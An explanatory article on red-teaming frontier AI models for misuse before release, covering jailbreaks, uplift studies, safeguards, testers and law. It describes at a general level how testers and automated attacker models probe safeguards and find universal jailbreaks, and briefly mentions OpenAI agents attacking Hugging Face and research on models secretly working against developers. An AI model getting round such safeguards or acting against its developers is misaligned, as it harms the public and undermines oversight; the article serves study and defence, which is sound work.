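# Red-teaming frontier AI models for misuse before release: purposes, ethics and priorities

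## What is pre-deployment red-teaming?

In pre-deployment red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and attack an AI model before its release to find out what harm it could do. Developers do this mainly with frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. A tester might ask an unreleased model for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, examine the response, and try another approach if the model refuses.

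The tester then writes up each attempt. At OpenAI, the record commonly includes the request, the answer, the kind of harm involved, a severity rating and the reasons for it, according to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. The developer weighs these records with other evidence when it decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which protections. It can release the same model with different protections for different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, covers a single model under two names. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public with extra protections that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser protections, and Anthropic limits direct access to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic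 kept the same arrangement for the next version in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### The basic terms

A harmless example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI tutor that is meant to explain things but not write their essays.

Misuse is harm that a person causes by deliberately using a model, as when a pupil gets an AI tutor to write an essay and hands it in. If the tutor gave a pupil the wrong exam date, that would be harmful but not misuse.

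Before testing, the school needs a threat model, which describes who might do harm, by what route, and where the tutor would help them. In one plausible threat model, a pupil has left an essay until the night before and can't write a decent one in time. Another pupil may plan to smuggle notes into the exam hall, but the tutor makes no difference to that, so there is little point in testing for it. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area of testing from a question such as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

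Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. A model that writes fluently may still provide little uplift if people could do nearly as well with a search engine and help from someone they know. Researchers measure it with uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a model.

Safeguards are measures that stop or limit misuse. The school could train the tutor to refuse essay requests, restrict it to registered pupils, and have a teacher review the logs. It could also add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those that appear dangerous (here, anything that looks like a finished essay). Developers combine such measures so that one can catch what another misses. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, which summarises the International AI Safety Report,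 lists trained refusals, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and tracking after release. Fable 5.1's protection against cyber misuse has two stages. A quick check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes whatever looks cyber-related to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older Claude model answers the blocked request instead.

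A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, such as a wording that makes an AI tutor write a pupil's essay when it is meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The pupil's wording would be universal if it also produced lab reports, exam answers and forged sick notes.

### Testing abilities and testing safeguards

The school needs to find out whether the tutor could write a passable essay and whether the safeguards would stop it from doing so. One test won't answer both questions, because a tutor that refuses every essay request may or may not be able to write one, and the school would find out which only after somebody had found a jailbreak.

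Developers therefore often test abilities on a helpful-only model, a version that they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic generally used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for its expert red-teaming and uplift trials in biology and chemistry, because refusals would otherwise have made the model look weaker than it was. Even the helpful-only version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

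Another reason to test a model without its safeguards is that they may not last. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) recommended giving outside evaluators versions without safety measures because users may find jailbreaks. If someone steals or leaks the model, or the developer publishes it for anyone to download, users may be able to remove the safeguards entirely and use whatever abilities the model has.

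Testing the safeguards instead requires the model as it will ship, with its classifiers switched on. In the same system card, results with and without safeguards differ widely. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) in 245 of 250 trials on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, the browser's maker, had already fixed these flaws in a later version, and the trials left out some of the browser's normal defences. With safeguards on, testers from the firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. They got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. Because the tasks differed, the gap between these results doesn't measure how much the safeguards achieve. Readers still need both results, since anyone who saw only the Firefox figure would overestimate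 what an ordinary user can get out of the model, and the Trajectory Labs result gives little idea of what it could do without safeguards.

### How it differs from benchmarks and monitoring

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. The school could write a hundred essay requests, give them to the tutor every term and count the refusals. This test takes little work to run and repeat, and it would show whether this year's tutor refuses more often than last year's, but it would miss any trick that nobody had thought to put on the list. Red-teamers look for such tricks and change their approach according to what they find.

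Red-teamers sometimes find problems nobody was looking for. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can hold spoken conversations, found unintended cases where the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI then built protections against this and an evaluation to detect it. Developers often turn red-teamers' findings into evaluations. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts like those its red-teamers had written, then turned the enlarged set into an automatic test.

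The two methods have become harder to tell apart as AI systems have taken over some of the attacking. In one of Anthropic's tests, a helpful-only model acts as the red-teamer in place of a human. It can query the safeguarded model up to 400 times and change its approach when the safeguards block it. The test is adversarial and adaptive, but it also produces a score that Anthropic can compare across models. OpenAI likewise tested GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and then ran new rounds of automated attacks.

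Monitoring begins once real users arrive. A teacher who reads the AI tutor's logs may spot a form of cheating that no tester imagined, but only after a pupil has tried it. Red-teamers work before release, so they have to guess what people will do. Their results also become outdated as developers change their systems after launch. For that reason, the UK government advised repeating evaluations at regular intervals after release, especially when a major update has made the old ones obsolete.

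### From war games to weapons tests

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The practice reached computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had teams probe the defences of classified systems. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Defense Department set up formal red-team units with the broader task of challenging widely shared assumptions.

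Majumdar and colleagues think AI developers have taken on too little of that broader task. They say companies mostly look for flaws in models they have already built, and that red teams should also ask, much earlier, whether a model is worth building and how the people and institutions around it might fail. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, also want a wider scope, but by treating AI red-teaming as a branch of computer-security red-teaming. They argue that attackers go for the weakest link, whether it is in the AI or in the ordinary software around it. The older field also has formal rules of engagement and established procedures for disclosing flaws. Others think AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software and needs its own institutions.

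Sinha and colleagues concede that a programmer can often repair an ordinary software flaw with a small change to the code, whereas many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Finding a jailbreak therefore does not show developers how to prevent every similar one, which is a large part of why they rely on several layers of safeguards.

Early red-teaming of generative AI looked largely for offensive output. OpenAI has brought in outside testers since DALL-E 2 in 2022. Testers of its image generators found a way around the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and the company strengthened those defences before launch. Priorities shifted towards national security with GPT-4 in 2023. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's priority areas included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. Anthropic ran a project on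 biological risks the same year.

Governments took up the practice almost immediately. In July 2023, leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House that included this kind of testing. An executive order later that year defined AI red-teaming as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, most often by adversarial methods. The definition covers discriminatory output as well as misuse, and the term has stayed that broad, so a company that says only that it red-teamed its model has not specified which dangers it looked for. The order also led to a US AI Safety Institute, which was housed in NIST, the American standards agency. NIST (2024) describes the institute as responsible for developing tests and guidelines.

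### Who tests, and when

AI companies do most pre-deployment red-teaming themselves. Anthropic ran most of its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. Internal teams see a model first and can work where trade secrets or legal limits would keep outsiders away, but they also work for the company that wants to sell the model.

Developers bring in outside experts partly for that reason and partly for what the experts know. It takes a virologist to judge whether a model's advice on a virus is sound. Anthropic's panel for Mythos 5.1 included specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence. Outside testers make the results somewhat more independent, though perhaps less than it first appears, because the developer's own staff generally make the first decisions about what to test. Specialist firms sell red-teaming as a service. Besides Trajectory Labs, Anthropic used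 10a Labs, which ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts against Fable 5.1, and Gray Swan, which has trained its own automated attacker.

Government institutes can draw on officials with security clearance, which matters when a test involves weapons. The American institute has changed its name twice, first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then to its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Under the first of these names, it agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which date from 2024, continue under revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August 2026 the White House also settled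 the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

When testing is voluntary, a government tester may depend on the developer for access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. Access cannot have ended altogether, because *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) review of Anthropic's November system card, includes a section on testing by the institute.

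In 2023, the UK government advised developers to begin by testing a model's predecessors before the model itself exists, then to test the model at set points during training, most thoroughly between training and release, and again after release. Anthropic similarly evaluates several snapshots of a model during training, then bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Ahmad and colleagues point out that early tests give the developer time to act, but their findings can become outdated if the model improves or gains new safeguards before launch. Late tests describe the released product more accurately but leave less time to change it.

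Waiting to test the finished product also misses dangers that arise before release. A thief can steal an unreleased model, and the AI Security Institute (2026) warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

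## Why do developers look for misuse in their own models?

Developers test for misuse before release because a release is hard to undo. A new model can reach a very large number of people on its first day, and anyone who finds a way to misuse it can share the method before the company notices. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still respond by adding a classifier, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. It loses those options if it publishes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), because people can then run the model on their own machines and the company can't get the copies back.

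According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), bad actors could probably get harmful biological abilities out of small models adapted from public weights, if the original models were capable enough. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can do very little about what testing finds.

### What the tests are for

The simplest purpose is to find out how dangerous today's models are, so that developers can compare later ones with them. Anthropic calls this a baseline of risk. In cybersecurity, for example, it gives its models capture-the-flag exercises, in which players find and exploit flaws in practice software. According to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the exercises in one public set within five attempts, up from about 5% for the company's best model a year earlier. An increase of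 that size in one year suggests that the score will soon rise further.

Comparisons like this can give early warning. Anthropic also worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University to test models on realistic practice networks of about 50 computers. The models could complete an attack only when the researchers gave them purpose-built software tools. Anthropic warned in March 2025 that later models might not need the tools. Eighteen months later, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was producing working exploits in nearly all of its Firefox trials. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the earlier results correctly suggested that models would become more capable.

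An early warning is useful only if the developer uses the time to build protections. Red-teamers help by finding what the safeguards need to catch and what already gets past them. In the same 2025 post, Anthropic said its biology results had led it to invest more in security measures, so that they would be ready before a model needed them.

Developers also need the results to decide whether and how to release a model. Anthropic has set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger protections, and it must test a model to tell whether the model has reached one. When it assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it relied partly on tests by the American and British government institutes.

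Governments also want the results because a new model may change what they have to defend against, and they know things that companies don't. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude's knowledge of nuclear and radiological risks in a classified environment. Government staff did the red-teaming because the information was so sensitive, and Anthropic shared what it had learned from testing for other kinds of weapon.

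### The 2023 biology project

In Anthropic's first project on biological risks, the company and leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months in 2023 testing whether its model could give harmful biological information, including information relevant to biological weapons.

Before judging any answers, the red team built threat models that defined what kind of information would be dangerous, how someone would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the answers would need to be. Anthropic explained that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. One harmful-sounding answer may therefore matter little if the next few are wrong.

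The experts then learned how to talk to the model and jailbreak it. They used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic applied to its public products. The team also developed quantitative evaluations, because Anthropic wanted tests it could repeat on later models without another 150 hours of expert time.

Anthropic found that the model sometimes produced detailed, accurate knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas it studied, but not in all of them. Anthropic also saw signs that larger models were more capable, and expected access to software tools to make them more capable still. It concluded that a model without protections could help a bad actor work faster than they could with only the internet, and could make some previously impossible tasks possible. It thought both effects were probably small at the time but growing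 fairly quickly.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strong this evidence was. Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive, so the published account has no scores and doesn't name the areas where the model did well. The comparison with the internet also seems to have rested on expert judgement. Anthropic said it still wanted to run experiments measuring how much models speed people up compared with a search engine.

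Anthropic then changed the model's training so that it could better distinguish harmful uses of biology from harmless ones, and found that this meaningfully reduced harmful answers. It also added classifiers, which made it harder to collect the many pieces of expert-level information an attacker would need. If an attacker needs a long chain of correct answers, a filter can be useful even when it misses some of them. Anthropic put both measures into its public model and briefed governments and other AI companies on the findings.

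The company also worried that, without protections, risks of this kind might be "actualized" within two to three years, rather than five or more. That put the danger period at roughly mid-2025 to mid-2026.

By March 2025, Anthropic's models had far more knowledge of biology than before. Within a year, Claude had gone from scoring below world-class virologists to comfortably above them on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Anthropic had also run small versions of the experiment it had wanted in 2023. Participants worked through a written scenario about acquiring a biological weapon, some with a Claude model and some with only the internet. The groups with Claude seemed to do better, but even the best plan made with Claude contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps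 and still fell short of its thresholds, though they were getting closer.

By September 2026, just after the forecast period ended, Anthropic was selling its newest model to the general public only with protections against risky biology work. The company was evidently treating the risk as serious on about the schedule it had predicted. But it never specified what would count as "actualized". The forecast has held up fairly well if it meant that models would become capable enough to need strong protections. But if it meant that somebody would use a model to cause harm, tests of the models can't show whether it was right.

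### Speed, trust and the law

Besides improving safety, red-teaming may help developers release models sooner. In 2025 Anthropic said an important benefit of the work was that it "helps us move faster, not slower". This seems plausible, since a company that has planned its tests and decided in advance which results would call for stronger security can spend less time arguing about each new model. But that argument treats red-teaming as a way to get models released, so it may not reassure people who hope red-teaming will slow releases.

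Developers also want people to trust their products. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives several reasons for inviting outsiders to test the company's models, including validating its safety claims, guarding against blind spots and building trust. Trust has commercial value. A bank or hospital choosing a model can't easily test it for dangerous abilities, so it may prefer a supplier whose claims somebody else has checked.

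Some developers also have legal duties, but American state laws mostly require them to disclose how they manage risk and do not specifically require red-teaming. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for their frontier models, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. The framework must cover the use of third parties to assess risk. Developers must also publish what type of testing they do and file it with the state, according to MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation. The law firm Latham & Watkins adds that they must release reports on their models' capabilities, the results of risk assessments and any third-party evaluations. A developer could perhaps comply using benchmarks alone, but one that promises red-teaming in its framework should have to carry it out, because the law requires developers to implement their frameworks.

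New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, which gives it a reason to finish its assessments by then. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that had no outside testing done could apparently comply by saying so. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed a requirement for third-party audits from an earlier draft.

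Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. An auditor may well want evidence that the developer has carried out a red-team exercise, though the audit itself is not one.

European law is more direct. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The accompanying Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit both the European code and SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers risks from cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, among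 others, as well as the use of outside experts.

The US federal government relies on developers' cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme through which the government can get access to certain models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird explains that the order directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough for the scheme. Tech Policy Press reports that the order rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release.

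Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests officials settled on in August cover hacking, and that the government can invite companies to take part but can't compel them. A developer that skipped biological testing would therefore not break the scheme's rules. On 10 September the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders had little chance to judge how demanding it was.

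### Can companies mark their own homework?

A company that red-teams its own model has a conflict of interest because it also makes money from selling the model. It could choose easy tests or stop testing early. It could also be tempted to overstate the model's dangers, because results that alarm biosecurity experts make the model sound impressive and may work as advertising.

The theory that companies publish misuse findings to advertise their models doesn't explain everything they publish. Anthropic's 2025 post reported that its models fell below its danger thresholds, made critical mistakes in biology and still lagged behind expert hackers. A company that only wanted its model to look powerful could have left these findings out. Alarming results can also cost a company sales if it then has to restrict the model. But a result can be both true and good publicity, so speculating about motives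 does little to show whether it is true. Letting somebody without a stake in the product repeat the test would help much more.

Others suspect that the testing is mostly for show. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming is "performative" unless an organisation records the problems, ranks them, fixes them and checks that the fixes haven't caused new ones. The 2023 biology project did lead to changes in the public model, so it wasn't just for show. But a company can do very little and still say that it red-teamed its model because, as Majumdar and colleagues also point out, experts have not agreed on what red-teaming should cover or how to assess it.

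Outside testers can find important problems, but to confirm a fix they need access to the repaired version too. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert red-teaming, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the institute could not confirm that the fix worked because it was unable to test the final version properly. Transformer argues that this left the public with only OpenAI's word.

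The American institute has further problems. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had begun to ask why. Former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others think the closer connection could bring the institute more influence and money. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. Even if nobody interferes with the tests, the public can't learn much from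 results the institute doesn't publish.

Private evaluators face restrictions too. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do by themselves, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it unusually good access, including to the model's raw written reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers can take it into account, but they can't know whether METR would otherwise have written something different.

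### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, which tells them little about how a developer uses and governs its models internally. As a remedy, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the company, with much the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as employees. It also recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way for evaluators to escalate their concerns.

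OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also listed what it wanted outsiders to examine, including whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and prevent uplift in cybersecurity and biology (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

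On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for its first embedded assessments, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessments will concentrate on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use, according to the passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. This work is important, but it won't reveal much about whether a customer could use a released model to plan an attack.

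The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also leave OpenAI with a good deal of control. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, which must approve each of them and decides whether to grant any further access they request. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce states that its staff will not have employee-like access.

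However, it has some protections for its independence. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. It keeps editorial control of its report and will say which requests for access OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Apollo negotiated another useful condition, that OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

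Several safety researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. She thought interviews were important because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but agreed that it did not meet the commitment.

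A White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September may bring more outside scrutiny. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

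## What can the tests show, and what can they miss?

Developers learn about a model's dangerous abilities mainly by giving it tests, asking experts to probe it, and running controlled studies of people who use it. Each method supports different conclusions, and a developer that confuses these conclusions can easily misjudge how dangerous a model is.

### Tests of knowledge and skill

A benchmark is the cheapest method. The school would test the AI tutor's ability by having a teacher grade the essays it writes, not by counting how often it refuses.

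Much of what Anthropic reported in March 2025 came from tests like this. On Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, its best model's score rose from about 5% to about a third in a year. On an easier set, written for high-school competitions, Claude went from solving less than a quarter of the exercises to nearly all of them. Models sometimes do well on public tests because the answers were in their training data, so Anthropic wrote extra exercises of its own and concluded that the improvement was real. The biology results were more uneven. Claude overtook virologists at laboratory troubleshooting but was still worse than experts at interpreting scientific figures.

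Other companies' models improved too. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing by the UK AI Security Institute, models first beat biologists with PhDs on the institute's open-ended questions in early 2024. By late 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts.

A low score can be good evidence that a model is safe. If the tutor can't write a decent paragraph however the testers ask, pupils are unlikely to get an essay out of it. A high score is harder to interpret. It shows that the model has knowledge an attacker might want, but not whether the attacker could use it. Once every new model gets nearly everything right, the test can no longer distinguish between them.

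### Expert probing

An expert can ask follow-up questions, challenge a vague answer and notice a mistake that would ruin a plan, as the biosecurity experts did over 150 hours in Anthropic's 2023 project. This probing can establish that a model has specific knowledge and show where its advice fails. In March 2025, some of Anthropic's experts noticed that the model showed more knowledge of certain aspects of weapons. Others thought its plans contained too many critical failures to work from start to finish. Both could be right, because a model can gain a lot of knowledge and still produce plans that each contain a fatal mistake.

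Experts can also compare a model with other sources of help they know well, as Anthropic asked biologists to do for its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The biologists found the model strong at bringing together published work but weaker when a task needed a new approach. A multiple-choice test would probably not have shown this difference.

Expert probing can't show how often a novice would succeed. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they may get more out of a model than a beginner would. Usually very few experts take part, too. Two did the red-teaming for chemical weapons in the Mythos Preview assessment, and a third might have disagreed with them.

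### Controlled uplift studies

An uplift study can measure what the model adds. Researchers randomly divide people into a group with the model and a group without it, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance at the start, so a large enough difference in their results is probably due to the model.

Suppose the school picks 40 pupils who struggle with essays. It gives 20 of them the AI tutor and lets the other 20 use only the internet. Eight pupils with the tutor write a passable essay (40%), compared with four of the others (20%). The success rate is twice as high with the tutor, but with groups this small, the whole difference could come from a few better writers being placed in the tutor group by chance.

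Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. For two groups of *n* people with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a common approximation is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

The square root is about 0.14 here, so the interval runs from about −8 to +48 percentage points. The difference is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a benefit of 40 points. The school could truthfully report "no significant uplift", but a parent would be wrong to conclude from this that there was no uplift.

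With 200 pupils in each group and the same success rates, the observed difference would still be 20 points, but the interval would run from about 11 to 29 points, so the school could be fairly confident that the tutor helps. Making the interval about a third as wide takes ten times as many pupils, which is one reason convincing trials are expensive.

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. If the tutor really doubles pupils' success rate, from 20% to 40%, a trial with 20 pupils per group will detect a significant difference less than a third of the time, so most trials of that size would show no significant uplift.

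### The early trials

The first trials of this kind in biology were mostly too small to detect moderate uplift. OpenAI's trial in early 2024 had 50 biology experts and 50 students. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than experts with only the internet. The difference for students was 0.25 points, and neither result was statistically significant.

RAND's 2024 study had only 15 teams, which planned a hypothetical biological attack with or without a language model. According to the comparison of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the study found no significant uplift (*p* = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The models still had their safeguards and sometimes refused to help, so the study partly measured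 how well the safeguards worked. The same comparison lists Anthropic's 2025 trial, in which participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. The figure for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70.

In that trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those made with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). In March 2025, by contrast, even the best plan made with Claude contained fatal mistakes.

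The groups had just 8 to 10 people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared seven developers that July and credited none of the other six with a human uplift trial (it apparently didn't count OpenAI's from 2024). A score 2.53 times as high also doesn't mean that a plan is 2.53 times as likely to work, because a plan can score well overall and still fail if one essential step is missing.

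Developers still run trials this small. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described one that compared the company's new model, Beam, with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Twenty novices had five hours to write a plan, using only the model assigned to them. One person with Kimi scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score. Reflection acknowledged that its estimates were uncertain but concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift.

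The trial can't support that conclusion, because both groups had a model and so it didn't measure what novices could do without one. The high scorer may have known more biology than the others. Or they may have been unusually good at getting help from the model. In that case, their score would be the most important result in the trial, since an attack needs only one person to succeed.

### The larger trials of 2025 and 2026

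Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Some could choose among leading models from mid-2025, and others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

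They also beat experts who were working without AI on three of the four task sets where a comparison was possible. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes that result less impressive. Participants also knew which group they were in, and a few found some of the questions posted online. These two problems could have distorted the estimate somewhat, but seem unlikely to account for a fourfold difference.

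UK AISI found a similar effect when it asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with frontier models as for those with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so comparing them can make an effect look larger than it is. If 20% of an internet-only group succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with the model, not the 94% you would get by multiplying the success rate by 4.7.

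All these participants produced answers or plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers registered the trial in advance, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

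The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher rate.

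Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance, by their later calculation, of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data than the main result, but it deserves less weight than a planned analysis because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. The best reading is probably that mid-2025 models helped novices a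 little in the laboratory, and that a very large effect was unlikely.

The result surprised the people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for their forecasts. The median forecast was that 27% of the model group would succeed. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. The forecasters had also put the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and they lowered it to 0.2% after seeing the results. Most evidently thought that novices' laboratory skills were only one part of the risk.

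### Why good answers don't always lead to success

The 57-person computer trial and the laboratory trial used models of roughly the same generation. Novices did about four times as well with the models as without them at a computer, but showed no detectable improvement in the laboratory.

Part of the gap may arise because errors add up over many steps. If a task has ten steps and someone gets each one right 90% of the time, they will complete all ten only about 35% of the time. A test that marks each answer separately would give the same person 90%.

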